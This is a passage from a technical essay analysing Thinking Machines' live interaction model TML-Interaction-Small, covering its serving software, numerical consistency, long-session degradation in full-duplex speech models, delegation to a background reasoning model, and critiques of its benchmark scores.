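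A session can only grow at the end. According to NVIDIA, the server cannot replace an earlier part, rewind, or drop the previous output. This suits conversation, because people can't change what they have already said, but makes a long conversation awkward to shorten. A developer would probably have to close the session and prefill a new one with a shorter version of the conversation.

SGLang also documents "session-aware radix caching", which is easy to confuse with streaming sessions. It only makes the server less likely to delete a session's data, and every request must still contain the whole prompt.

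The vLLM team had built a mechanism similar to the lab's with Meta and Mistral AI by January 2026. It keeps one request open for each session and queues any input that arrives while the model is busy. Its main example was live transcription, in which the model writes only one token for each new piece of sound, whereas TML-Interaction-Small also has to produce speech.

### Computing the expert layers

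The lab also changed how the server computes the expert layers, where a router picks a few experts for each token. Each token is by then a vector, or list of numbers, which the chosen experts multiply by large matrices. The usual method, grouped matrix multiplication, collects the tokens assigned to the same expert, pads each group to a convenient size, multiplies it by that expert's matrices, and returns the results to their original order.

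Grouping tokens by expert helps when each expert receives many tokens, because the processor can read the expert's matrices from memory once and use them for the whole group. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight. With 1,000 tokens, each expert receives about 62 on average. With ten tokens and random routing, the 80 assignments are spread over about 61 experts, an average of 1.3 tokens each. Grouping then saves very little reading, but the processor still has to do the sorting and padding.

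Thinking Machines uses "gather+gemv" instead. The kernel fetches the matrices of the experts that a token needs (the gather) and multiplies them directly by that token's vector (the gemv, short for general matrix-vector multiplication).

The lab credits earlier work from PyTorch and from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Wright, Cassano and Zhang probably describe the Cursor work in *Better MoE model inference with warp decode*. They found that five of the eight stages in the conventional method only rearranged data. Their kernels assign each number in the output to a group of 32 parallel lanes on the processor. The group reads the weights it needs, adds up the contributions of all eight experts and writes the result once.

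In Cursor's own tests, a model generated text 1.84 times as fast with this method. Its outputs were also 1.4 times closer to those of a full-precision calculation, because the method skips a rounding step.

Wright and colleagues still recommend grouping for prefill and large batches. TML-Interaction-Small has to prefill new input in every step, so the advantage depends on how many tokens arrive at once. Eight sound embeddings are a small batch, but a video frame could add about 200 image embeddings, and the server may combine several users' steps into one batch.

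NVIDIA's *MoE as Dense GEMM*, which addresses batches of tens to a few hundred tokens, does nearly the opposite. It treats all the experts as one large matrix multiplication, which avoids the sorting but adds arithmetic. Thinking Machines has not disclosed how many tokens its model processes per step, so outsiders can't tell which method would suit it best. The model may use different methods for sound and video.

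### Matching numbers in training and live use

TML-Interaction-Small also uses the lab's 2025 work on making a model produce identical output from identical input. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, so the lab's batch-invariant kernels keep that order the same for any batch size.

The model's sums must also match between training and live use. A training program can process a recorded conversation in one pass, whereas the server receives a live one in 200 ms pieces.

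Attention is the hardest operation to make consistent, because each new token needs a sum over the earlier ones. A common method splits the earlier tokens into a set number of equal parts, such as four parts of 250 for 1,000 tokens. If the conversation grows or the kernel uses a different number of parts, all the boundaries move and the order of addition changes.

Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the parts instead. In its example, 1,000 tokens make three parts of 256 and one of 232. As more tokens arrive, the full parts stay the same. The lab gives 4,096 tokens as a possible part size for the interaction model. When several processors share a calculation, the lab uses NVIDIA's NVLS technology to add up their results quickly and consistently.

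The lab says these kernels slow down the whole system by less than 5%. In its 2025 test, a job took about 60% longer with kernels of this kind. The two figures come from different systems, and the lab had barely optimised the 2025 code, so consistency probably doesn't require such a large slowdown. For a time, the interaction model ran faster with the new kernels, because the lab had also sped up communication between processors.

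Matching numbers matter most in reinforcement learning. If the serving and training programs disagree about probabilities, the model in effect learns from answers written by a slightly different model. The standard correction weights each token by a ratio,

r = p(training) / p(serving),

where p is the probability that each program gives the token. Small errors can add up over a long answer. If the two probabilities differ by 0.1% in the same direction for each of 1,000 tokens, the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. With batch-invariant kernels in both programs, as *Native Interaction Models* notes, the ratio is exactly 1.

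In the lab's 2025 experiment, the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, stayed around 0.001 with the standard correction, apart from occasional spikes. It stayed at zero with matching kernels. But both runs trained smoothly, and the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For the interaction model, the lab reports only that exact agreement was useful for stable training and debugging.

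The benefit for debugging is plausible. If two programs should agree to the last digit, any difference is a fault, and engineers don't have to guess whether a small one is harmless.

### Bad connections and larger models

Better serving software can't make up for sound that arrives late. If a piece of the user's speech is delayed, the server can wait for it, which delays every later step, or continue without it. The model could then mistake the gap for a pause and start talking. Because a session only grows at the end, the missing sound also can't be inserted later where it belongs. The lab expects more reliable systems and better training to reduce the problem.

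Model size is another limit, and the lab's larger pretrained models were too slow to serve live in May 2026. To generate a token, the processor has to read all the parameters the token uses. If each parameter is one byte, the processor reads 12 GB per token for TML-Interaction-Small. This takes about 3 ms at 3.95 terabytes a second, the rate Wright and colleagues reached on one NVIDIA B200 processor. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need about 30 ms per token, so it could generate only six tokens in a 200 ms step, even if it spent no time on input. Several processors can share the reading, but they then have to exchange results.

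Inkling has 975 billion total parameters, and LMSYS reports speeds of up to 171 tokens a second for each user on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, or about 34 tokens per 200 ms. This speed is for generating text from a complete prompt, so it doesn't show that Inkling could handle new sound and video in every step. It does suggest that a large total size need not make generation too slow.

### How live models decline over long sessions

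The lab says streaming sessions handle short and medium conversations well, but very long ones still need careful context management. The vLLM project says that if each token in an endless stream attends to everything before it, memory and computation grow without limit, so the developer has to cut the context. OpenAI compacts the context during a call.

A model can also start to behave badly before it runs out of memory. Kim, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested Moshi, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. Each model held 90 simulated English conversations about everyday topics, each intended to last ten minutes.

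A language model played the user, with speech recognition and synthesis, and responded to what the tested model said. The simulated user waited for the tested model to finish speaking and never deliberately interrupted. If the tested model did not answer in time, the simulated user rephrased the request, and three failures in a row ended the session. The researchers measured time by the length of the audio, so slow computing did not count against a model.

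All four models got worse, in different ways:

| Model | How it declined |
|---|---|
| Moshi | It failed to answer in time 12.7% of the time in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth. By ten minutes, 96.7% of sessions had ended early. |
| PersonaPlex | Conversation quality fell from 4.90 out of 5 in the first minute to 1.08 in the last. |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Quality fell from 4.62 to 1.03, mostly in the last two or three minutes. |
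| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Its median delay rose from 0.39 seconds in the first minute to 1.89 in the ninth, and 66.7% of sessions ended early. Quality stayed above 4 when it did answer. |

In the last minute, the speech of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat hardly matched the text the models had generated for it, with word error rates of about 98%. Their voices also changed. The findings largely held when GPT-Live simulated the user, with interruptions and backchannels.

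The study did not include TML-Interaction-Small, which is much larger than Moshi, PersonaPlex or MiniCPM-o and may have been trained on longer conversations. Still, the results show that fast access to the whole conversation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Discarding the beginning doesn't fully solve the problem either, since PersonaPlex keeps only the last four minutes and still broke down.

Kim and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. In the first part, a model learns from its own behaviour in short conversations. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, starts each of five short segments afresh with a summary of what came before. The student processes the same segments as one continuous ten-minute conversation and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The training used 400 generated conversations for each model and changed only a small set of added parameters.

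The second part compresses the context. The model keeps roughly the last ten seconds in full and reduces each earlier second to a single "gist" token. Each gist token can draw on the ones before it, so older information can remain available after the model discards the original tokens.

Together, the two parts raised PersonaPlex's quality score in minutes eight to ten from 1.29 to 3.84, and Raon-SpeechChat's from 1.63 to 4.19. MiniCPM-o still failed to answer in time in 34.6% of cases, down from 66.7%. Compression gave it no benefit over training alone at this length.

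Compression mattered more in 20-minute conversations, twice the length used in training. With training alone, all three models' speech became almost unrelated to their text. With both training and compression, PersonaPlex still scored 3.53 for quality at the end, and Raon-SpeechChat scored 3.29. MiniCPM-o's answers stayed good, but 76.7% of its sessions ended early.

Compression also slowed the growth of the key-value cache by more than 90%. Without it, MiniCPM-o's cache grew by about 110 MB a minute, and the main network's processing time per frame rose from 96 ms after one minute to 231 ms after 20. MiniCPM-o can still keep up because its steps last a second, but a model with 200 ms steps would fall behind. With compression, the time rose only from 114 to 127 ms.

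The drawback is poorer memory. The researchers told each model a fact at the start of a session and asked about it after up to ten minutes of silence. The original MiniCPM-o gave the right answer 85–87% of the time, however long the silence. A compressed version tuned for stability was right 36% of the time immediately and 29% after ten minutes. A user who mentions an allergy at the start of a cooking session would need the model to remember it later.

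## The second model that reasons in the background

TML-Interaction-Small has to read new input and produce speech or silence in every 200 ms micro-turn, which leaves it little time to think. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer a hard problem. At the 3 ms per token estimated earlier for one processor, the model could write only about 65 tokens in a micro-turn, even if it spent no time listening or speaking. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 15 seconds, or 75 micro-turns, during which the model would neither hear the user nor reply.

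The model could instead reason a little in each step, but at 20 tokens a step, the same reasoning would take 50 seconds and would still come from a model small enough to run live. *DuplexOmni* describes the general problem with having one model do everything in sequence: long reasoning interrupts the conversation, and shorter reasoning makes the answers worse.

Thinking Machines leaves long reasoning and tool use to the background model, while the interaction model answers follow-up questions and takes in new input. The lab says this gives users the abilities of a reasoning model with the response time of one that answers immediately. That response time can only apply to the first words of a reply, because the full answer isn't ready until the background model finishes.

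### From question to answer

When a request needs more reasoning than the interaction model can do immediately, the interaction model delegates it by sending the background model the whole conversation instead of a single question. The background model returns results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them up at a moment that suits what the user is doing.

In this invented example, the user has already mentioned spending the weekend on the island of Mull.

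| Time | User | Interaction model | Background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–2.0 s | "When's the last ferry back on Sunday?" | Listens | Idle |
| 2.4 s | Silent | Hands over the task and says "I'll check" | Receives the conversation |
| 3.4–5.4 s | "Do I need walking boots?" | Listens | Searches for Mull ferry times |
| 5.8 s | Listens | "Yes, if you're going up the hills" | Reads a timetable |
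| 8.6 s | "OK, boots, a raincoat and…" | Receives the result but stays silent | Returns "19:10" |
| 10.2 s | Pauses | "Maybe a torch. And the last ferry on Sunday is at ten past seven" | Idle |

The question doesn't name the island, so a background model that received only the question would have to guess or ask. The search takes 6.2 seconds, or 31 micro-turns, during which the interaction model can still talk about boots. When the result arrives, the user is in the middle of a sentence, so the interaction model holds the result for another 1.6 seconds. Interrupting would have been right if the user had been about to miss the ferry.

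### What the lab leaves unexplained

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng et al., 2026) points out that the lab does not explain how its model signals a handover or how results enter the live conversation. Goedecke guesses that the signal is an ordinary tool call and that the results go into the interaction model's context alongside the sound and video.

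It is also unclear whether the lab trained the two models together. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* states that it did, but the lab's post describes joint training only for the parts of the interaction model. The post also does not explain what happens to a search in progress if the user says "actually, we're coming back on Saturday."

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA built a system that shows one way to fill in these details. Their speech model produces a special token when a request needs a tool, then says a short phrase such as "Let me pull that up". A text model receives a transcript of the user's words, calls the tools and writes an answer. The system inserts this answer into the speech model's text stream, and the speech model repeats it word for word. The speech model stays silent between the short phrase and the answer, so it could not have answered the question about boots.

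### The designs it builds on

The lab credits three earlier designs. In Sakana AI's *KAME* (Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), the second model is a large text model that works alongside a version of Moshi throughout the conversation. While the user is still speaking, a speech recogniser sends partial transcripts to the text model, which drafts an answer to each one. The drafts enter Moshi through an extra "oracle" stream, where newer drafts take priority. Moshi can start speaking immediately and adjust what it says as better drafts arrive.

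Recorded conversations contain no such drafts, so the researchers had another language model write them. That model had to guess the answer for the first half of each question, then relied increasingly on the real answer. *Learning Natural Conversational Behavior in Tandem Speech-to-Speech Models with Randomized Guidance* (2026) calls this step a bottleneck because generating drafts for every example makes it hard to train on large collections of real speech.

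On spoken questions about reasoning, science and the humanities, KAME scored 6.43 out of 10, compared with 2.05 for a Moshi model trained on the same conversations. Both had a median delay of zero, which means they often started answering before the question ended. A conventional chain of speech recognition, text model and speech synthesis scored 7.70 but took 2.1 seconds to start answering. The text model's final drafts scored 7.79 on their own, so KAME lost quality mainly by speaking too soon. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes KAME for wasting computing power by calling the text model at fixed intervals, even when the conversation doesn't require it.

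*MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) trained Kyutai's Moshi to produce a special token only when a question seems to need outside knowledge. The system then waits half a second for the transcript to catch up and sends it to a language model or search engine. Meanwhile, Moshi says something that doesn't depend on the result, such as "Let me check that for you". The design allows two seconds for the search, because spoken answers usually take longer than that to get to the point.

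MoshiRAG answered 69.6% of spoken TriviaQA questions correctly when a 27-billion-parameter text model supplied the information, while the original Moshi answered 22.8% correctly. Replacing the text model with GPT-4.1 raised MoshiRAG's score to 78.2% without retraining. A Moshi trained on the same conversations but without retrieval reached 29.7%, so most of the gain came from the outside information. The key part of MoshiRAG's answer arrived 3.1 seconds after the question, a second later than in the original.

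MoshiRAG's spoken answers lost some of the information in the retrieved text. On a set of school mathematics problems, the retrieved text was right 66.2% of the time, but the spoken answer was right only 33.9% of the time. Having the text model summarise its work first raised the spoken figure to 51.2%. MoshiRAG compresses the text to a quarter of its length, since 250 tokens would otherwise take 20 seconds to feed in. Go and colleagues argue that compression makes exact figures hard to pass on, and they insert the full text in one pass instead. With GPT-4.1, their system's spoken answers to the same problems were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 43.2% for MoshiRAG, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

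Alibaba's Qwen omni models are a looser precedent. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Thinker, which writes the reply, and a Talker, which turns the Thinker's text and internal representations into speech as they arrive. Alibaba trained the two together as a single model. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, it followed spoken instructions about as well as written ones. But the Talker voices only what the Thinker writes, so it cannot chat while the Thinker works on something else. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version that separates the Thinker and Talker further, so that a search tool or safety filter can change the text before the Talker speaks it.

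OpenAI's GPT-Live also hands harder questions to a separate model, GPT-5.5, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

### What the second model adds to the scores

On BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, the lab's system answered 75.7% correctly without the background model and 96.5% with it. The test doesn't measure how well the two models work together while a user keeps talking, because it is turn-based and the system hears each complete question before answering. The lab also didn't report how long users would wait for a delegated answer. The system's 0.40-second turn-taking latency comes from a different test, which the lab ran without the background model.

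The lab's scores on FD-bench V3, 82.8% for response quality and 68.0% for pass@1, also depend on the background model. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests, with the hesitations and corrections of ordinary speech. Each request requires one or more tool calls to simulated services. In one request, the user wants to convert $1,000 to euros, pay a credit card from a different account and check the card's benefits. To pass, a system must call exactly the right tools with every detail correct. For response quality, GPT-4o judges whether the system's spoken reply did what the user wanted.

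The lab designed the background model to handle most tool use and ran this test with that model switched on. It published no score with the background model off, so the results measure the two models together and provide little information about the interaction model alone.

In other systems, scores can depend a good deal on components besides the live model. When Hu and colleagues kept their speech model and replaced a 30-billion-parameter text model with a 235-billion-parameter one, response quality rose from 54% to 67% and pass@1 from 44% to 48%. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 69%, one point above the lab's result, with a live model of only 9 billion parameters. A high score on this test therefore does not require a large interaction model.

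Goedecke suggests, in what he calls an uncharitable reading, that adding a strong reasoning model was an easy way for the lab to get impressive scores. His charitable reading is that any model fast enough for live conversation needs some way to hand off hard tasks. He thinks both are probably true.

The lab stars the scores that used the background model, and for BigBench Audio it also gives the lower score without it, 75.7%. But its table lists the combined system among "instant" models, next to rivals set to minimal reasoning, which makes the starred results look better than they should. Testing the two models together is still reasonable, because it shows what users will get. The 75.7% score is the better measure of the interaction model itself, and it is respectable, since the other instant models scored between 71.3% and 81.4%.

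### How delegation can fail

The lab published no test of delegation itself, so the evidence on failures comes from other systems.

A live model can miss a task it should hand over, or hand one over needlessly. Hu and colleagues' speech model recognised 92–97% of single requests that needed a tool. When no available tool fitted the request, their system called one about 19% of the time. Misses add up in longer tasks. If a task needed seven handovers and the model had a 95% chance of catching each, it would catch all seven only about 70% of the time. Training the model to delegate also seems to have hurt its timing. It spoke during 68% of users' pauses, compared with 53% for a version without that training.

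The handover can also come too early or too late. In one of Lin and colleagues' recordings, the user asks for a flight to Rome and then changes it to Milan. Gemini Live called the flight search 2.3 seconds before the user finished, and searched for Rome. Ultravox, another voice model, usually said something like "Let me check on that" before it called any tool. On average, it made its first call 6.0 seconds after the user stopped speaking and answered after 8.4 seconds.

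Goedecke wonders whether the interaction model will keep taking back what it has just said as better results arrive. KAME does something similar, correcting itself when a new draft contradicts what it has said. Kuroki and colleagues consider this natural in conversation, but it makes answers repetitive. Users may mind the corrections more if they have already acted on the first answer.

A model that says only "let me check" avoids contradicting itself, but the words just fill time. On FD-bench V3, Hu and colleagues' system used such filler in 83–85% of cases and Go and colleagues' in 96%, compared with 17% for GPT-Realtime in Lin and colleagues' tests. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), developers write a filler message for each tool. The message has to be long enough to cover a slow search but short enough not to delay a fast one. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) replaces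 stock phrases with remarks about how the reasoning is going. This reduced silence, but the researchers had not yet run a controlled comparison with ordinary filler.

Some answers never reach the user. Gemini Live gave no spoken reply in 22 of Lin and colleagues' 100 scenarios, although it had called tools in 86% of those 22.

The hardest problem may be that users change their minds during a long task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a game and a shopping plan, then says "make it sixty dollars". If the system misjudges which task the user means, it will change the game instead of the shopping plan. A system may also present a first draft after the user has asked for something different or, if it can see, give advice about a scene that has already changed.

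Jarvis, which coordinates a live model and a background model, numbers the versions of every task and discards results for versions the user has replaced. It counts an answer as delivered only once the user has heard all of it. Replacing Alibaba's coordinating software with Jarvis, while keeping the same two models, raised completed customer-service tasks from 29 to 192 out of 278.

That result fits poorly with Thinking Machines' expectation that hand-built components around a model will be outperformed as models improve. In Jarvis, a model makes the judgements, but ordinary code enforces them. A larger interaction model might learn to track changing tasks by itself, but the lab has not shown that its model can.

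## Interrupting, acknowledging and speaking up unprompted

When the background model returns a result, the interaction model still has to choose a good moment to mention it. It makes a similar choice in every 200 ms step, so it can help or annoy people in more ways than a turn-based assistant can.

### Four behaviours

If a model is reading out a recipe and the user says, "Wait, I've got no butter," the model should stop and suggest something else. This is called yielding, and most voice models can do it. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice models on 4,691 short cases. Ten of the models had the live connection that the interruption tests required, and each of them stopped in at least 94% of cases.

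Knowing when to keep talking is harder. When the models should have continued, for instance because the user had only said "mhm", the four commercial models did so in 57–73% of cases. GPT-Realtime-2.1, a newer version of the OpenAI model that Thinking Machines tested, had the lowest rate. When the user's remark meant that the answer should become shorter or simpler, the models usually kept talking, but only about 5% of those answers changed as they should have.

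The model might backchannel by saying "oh no" while a user describes a dinner party that went wrong, and letting them carry on. Thirteen of the 14 models in *DuplexAct* backchanneled at the right moment in at most about 6% of cases. The other, Raon-SpeechChat, did so in 31% of cases. Its developers trained it with a special token for backchannels.

Written instructions can help a full-duplex system decide when to speak. *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six systems rules about this across 912 test cases. Gemini Live followed a rule to backchannel in 50% of cases, compared with 7.5% without the rule. It always responded when the user checked for attention with a phrase like "you know?", but only 17% of the time when the user paused in an emotional story. The other five systems scored between 0 and 12.5% on backchannels. People who took the same test matched the expected answer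 on backchannels only 64% of the time, so the right moment is partly subjective.

A model may also have to speak over someone on purpose. If the user's grandmother explains the dish in Spanish, the model can translate into English while she is still talking. Her voice is a reason to keep translating, but it would be a reason to stop if the model were reading out the recipe, so the model can't tell from the sound alone whether to keep talking.

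The last behaviour is proactive interjection, in which the model speaks without a new request. It might say "that's six minutes" because the user earlier asked for a reminder about the eggs, or it might say "the pan is smoking" because it sees smoke, even though nobody asked it to watch for that. All five of the lab's tests of these abilities start with an instruction, so they test only the first kind of interjection.

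### The lab's five tests

Thinking Machines wrote two of the tests itself. TimeSpeak tests whether a model can say the right thing at times the user sets, for example by giving a breathing reminder every four seconds. CueSpeak tests whether it can respond to a cue while the user is talking. In one example, the user asks the model to give the correct word in the original language whenever they slip into another language. The lab designed the examples so that a model has to talk at the same time as the user to get full marks.

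Each example in these two tests has one expected meaning and one time window. A language model judges the response and gives credit only if both the content and the timing are right. The lab adapted the other three tests from existing video collections.

The lab presents the scores in a chart, and *Native Interaction Models* lists them. The lab ran every test, with GPT-Realtime-2 set to minimal reasoning.

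| Test | Task | Score | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | Speak at times the user sets | % correct in content and timing | 64.7 | 4.3 |
| CueSpeak | Respond to a cue while the user talks | % correct in content and timing | 81.7 | 2.9 |
| RepCount-A | Count repeated movements aloud | % of final counts within one of the true number | 35.4 | 1.3 |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Answer a question when the video shows the answer | Quality and timing, 0–100 | 33.5 | 25.0 |
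| Charades | Say "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends | Average overlap with the true interval, 0–100 | 32.4 | 0 |

The lab did not say how many examples TimeSpeak and CueSpeak contain or how wide the time windows are. A reminder due every four seconds is much easier to get right with a three-second window than with a half-second one.

In RepCount-A, the model hears a request to count an exercise such as push-ups, then watches a video of someone doing it. The lab scores only the last number the model says after the second-to-last repetition, and accepts it if it is within one of the correct count.

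### How ProactiveVideoQA rewards silence

The 25.0 for GPT-Realtime-2 looks respectable until one knows that a model gets the same score for saying nothing. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ProactiveVideoQA*, wanted a score that reflects when an answer arrives as well as whether it is right. For each interval of video in which an answer is due, a language model grades everything the tested model has said in that interval so far. The grade is 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a mostly correct one. Until the model speaks, its grade is 0.5, because Wang and colleagues consider silence better than a wrong answer. The score for the interval is

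100 × (sum of each grade × the time it lasted) / (2 × length of the interval).

A model that stays silent throughout is graded 0.5 out of 2 the whole time, so it scores 25. The setting the lab used also halves the delay before each response, which reduces the penalty for lateness. If an answer is due during a ten-second interval and the model answers correctly after four seconds, the test counts the answer as arriving after two seconds, and the score is 100 × (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 8) / 20 = 85. A wrong answer at the same moment would score 5.

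The lab's score of 33.5 is therefore only 8.5 points better than silence. A model would get this score if it answered instantly and correctly in 11% of the intervals and said nothing in the rest. It could also get this score by answering correctly much more often but losing points for wrong answers. The lab published only the average, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

### What an overlap of 32% means

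In Charades, the lab measures how well the interval between the model's "start" and "stop" matches the interval of the real action. It divides the time the two intervals share by the total time either one covers. If someone sweeps the floor from second 10 to second 20 and the model says "start" at 12 and "stop" at 24, the shared time is eight seconds and the total is 14, for a score of 57%.

A good live model still loses points here because it can't recognise an action before the action begins. If it says both words one second late, it scores 82% on a ten-second action but only 50% on a three-second one. Short actions could account for part of the low average.

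A model that said "start" at the beginning of every clip and "stop" at the end would score the fraction of the clip that the action fills. The lab did not report this baseline, so it is hard to judge how much of the 32.4% comes from tracking the action.

### Why a turn-based rival scores near zero

When asked to count push-ups in a video, a turn-based voice product says something like "Sure thing!" and waits for the user to speak again. No one does, so nothing prompts the model to look at the push-ups and speak. More reasoning doesn't help. Thinking Machines reports that the other rivals, including those set to think longer, did about as badly as GPT-Realtime-2 or worse, either staying silent or giving wrong answers.

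When the lab asked spoken questions about video clips, GPT-Realtime-2 was right 57.5% of the time and TML-Interaction-Small 54.0%, so the near-zero scores are weak evidence of how well the rivals can see. GPT-Realtime-2 had nothing to prompt it to speak, but a developer could add a timer for reminders, or a program that sends each new piece of video to the model and asks whether there is anything to say.

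In 2025, Wang and colleagues used software to prompt ordinary video models repeatedly. It divided each video into pieces of two or five seconds and asked GPT-4.1 after each piece whether it had a new answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 53.4 across the four categories of video, compared with 33.5 for the lab's model. MMDuet, an older model that decides for itself when to reply, averaged 33.4.

Those models had easier conditions in some ways, because they read the question and wrote the answer, whereas the lab's model had to hear the question and speak the answer in real time. The lab may also have weighted the categories differently. Still, the results contradict the lab's statement that no existing model could meaningfully perform any of the three video tasks. The statement is fairer if applied only to the live voice products that developers could buy in May 2026. The results also support using the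 kind of outside component that the lab expects better models to make unnecessary, since a simple one around a strong model seems to have worked well in this test.

### Why the lab's own scores are low

TML-Interaction-Small missed about a third of the TimeSpeak examples, and its counts of push-ups and similar actions were off by more than one nearly two-thirds of the time. The lab did not publish an analysis of the errors, but the tasks suggest some causes.

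Small errors add up when a model watches continuously. If it detects each repetition with a probability of 90%, never counts one twice, and makes its errors independently, its count after 20 repetitions has a 39% chance of being within one of the true number, close to the lab's 35.4%. At 95% per repetition, the chance rises to 74%. A fairly good counter can therefore get a poor score, and a modest improvement in perception could raise that score a lot.

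TimeSpeak and CueSpeak also score a correct reminder just outside the window the same as no reminder. The lab's model did better on both tests than on the video tests, which fits the idea that it is weaker at understanding video. CueSpeak mostly requires the model to understand speech, and TimeSpeak requires it to keep time, which the regular micro-turns make easier.

People's scores on ProactiveVideoQA were not very high either, ranging from 38.2 to 53.6 across the four categories. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the awkwardness of having to pause the video and write an answer each time. These scores are therefore a poor guide to the highest possible score.

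Talkative models probably score too high on these tests. ProactiveVideoQA grades only what a model says while an answer is due, so pointless remarks at other times don't lower the score. RepCount-A uses only the last number. For TimeSpeak and CueSpeak, the lab describes no penalty for extra speech outside the window. A user would mind an assistant that gave every reminder on time but also interrupted ten times for no reason.

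### Earlier models that watch and decide when to reply

The academic video prototypes that the lab cites had already worked on the same decision, mostly without speech. *MMDuet2* (2025) represents live watching as an ordinary exchange of messages, so developers can use it with standard software. When Wang and colleagues tested its predecessor, MMDuet, between 81% and 99% of its follow-up replies within an answer interval duplicated something it had already said. The *MMDuet2* researchers used reinforcement learning to make replies more accurate, better timed and less repetitive. According to *AURA* (Lu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), they based the reward on the ProactiveVideoQA score, so they did not have to label the exact time of each ideal reply. *MMDuet2* leaves speech to future work.

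Text avoids several problems of live conversation, since a written reply appears at once and doesn't drown out the user.

AURA speaks with the help of a separate speech recogniser and synthesiser. It builds on an 8-billion-parameter video model from Alibaba. It processes video in pieces of about one second, and after each piece it produces either text or a single token that means silence. It keeps only the last 30 seconds of video and the text of about ten earlier exchanges, so it can run for a long time without filling its memory.

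With this design, AURA can see, but it receives the user's words only as a transcript, so it can't react to a cough, a wrong note on a piano or a hesitant tone. The design keeps AURA small enough to run on two processors, and its developers released it for others to use.

AURA's successor shows how hard it is to train a model that should usually do nothing. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answering*, report that silence was the right choice in about 95–97% of the training steps for AURA 2.0. A model could be right nearly all the time by never speaking. They therefore average the errors for silence and speech separately and give both equal weight. If p is the probability the model gives to the right choice, the penalty is

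(1 − p)² × (−log p).

The penalty is 0.17 when p = 0.5 and about 0.000001 when p = 0.99, so training concentrates on the choices that are hard for the model. A model with 200 ms steps has an even larger imbalance, because it makes five choices for every one AURA 2.0 makes. The lab has not said how it dealt with this.

AURA 2.0 averages 50.8 on ProactiveVideoQA. On another video test, where a model has to wait for the evidence before answering, it answered too early only 1.3% of the time, compared with 95% for JoyAI-VL-Interaction, but its caution also meant that it failed to answer at all in 24% of cases.

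### Teaching a model when to speak

A voice model may already contain much of the information it needs to time its replies. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi and had them play an agent and a customer arranging a medical appointment. They generated 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, then trained small networks to predict the timing of the conversation from one copy's internal activations.

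The small networks could predict when a stretch of speech was about to end, and whether the same speaker would continue. They did better than chance even when using Moshi's state from almost two seconds earlier. This was true of the listening copy as well as the speaking one. Adding noise to the connection made the predictions worse, which suggests that Moshi uses what it hears to keep track of the other speaker.

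Yet NVIDIA found that Moshi hardly ever waits through a user's pause. If its internal state does indicate that the speaker will continue, this has little effect on when Moshi talks. The evidence is limited because all the conversations followed one scenario. Riera and colleagues suspect that the small networks partly learned the typical rhythm of these conversations, since the networks' predictions stayed above chance even at the longest delays. A model may also interpret speech from a copy of itself more accurately than speech from a person.

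The reinforcement learning method of Li and colleagues, DuplexPO, tries to improve the use of such information. The model generates several continuations of each key moment in a recorded human conversation, and training favours those that score better than the group's average. The part of the score for starting a turn is

exp(−τ² / 2σ²),

where τ is how much earlier or later than the human the model began to speak, and σ sets how much error the score tolerates. The score is 1 for perfect timing and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Other parts reward backchannels near the human ones and penalise a model for talking on after an interruption.

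On recorded telephone calls, the average error in starting time fell from 0.98 to 0.69 seconds. On FD-bench V3's recordings of hesitant speech, the delay before a reply fell from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds, and the share of replies that began while the user was speaking fell from 8% to 5%. Ordinary training on the same conversations, which imitated them whole instead of practising the key moments, lengthened the delay to 14.24 seconds.

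DuplexPO treats one person's timing as correct, although another person might have waited longer or said nothing. It also rewards the model for speaking when a human spoke, whatever the human's reason. It can teach a model when it is polite to speak, but it doesn't directly teach it to detect a user's false statements.

### Speaking when asked and when needed

Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested this last ability in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*. They wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds each and made ten versions of each, differing only in one sentence or the silence after it. The sentence was a harmless remark, a question to the model, a false statement or a description of something dangerous the speaker was about to do. The researchers shortened the pauses between words so that the model had to respond to the content instead of a silence.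 They measured how often it started speaking within four seconds and said at least four words.

| What the model hears | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| A direct question | 15% | 34% | 1% |
| A false claim | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| A dangerous plan | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| A harmless sentence, then 1.5 seconds of silence | 12% | 83% | 98% |

False claims barely affected how often PersonaPlex spoke up, and it did so only slightly more often for dangerous plans. It was far more likely to respond to silence after a harmless remark. A version of PersonaPlex with extra reinforcement learning spoke after only 2% of false claims and 4% of dangerous plans.

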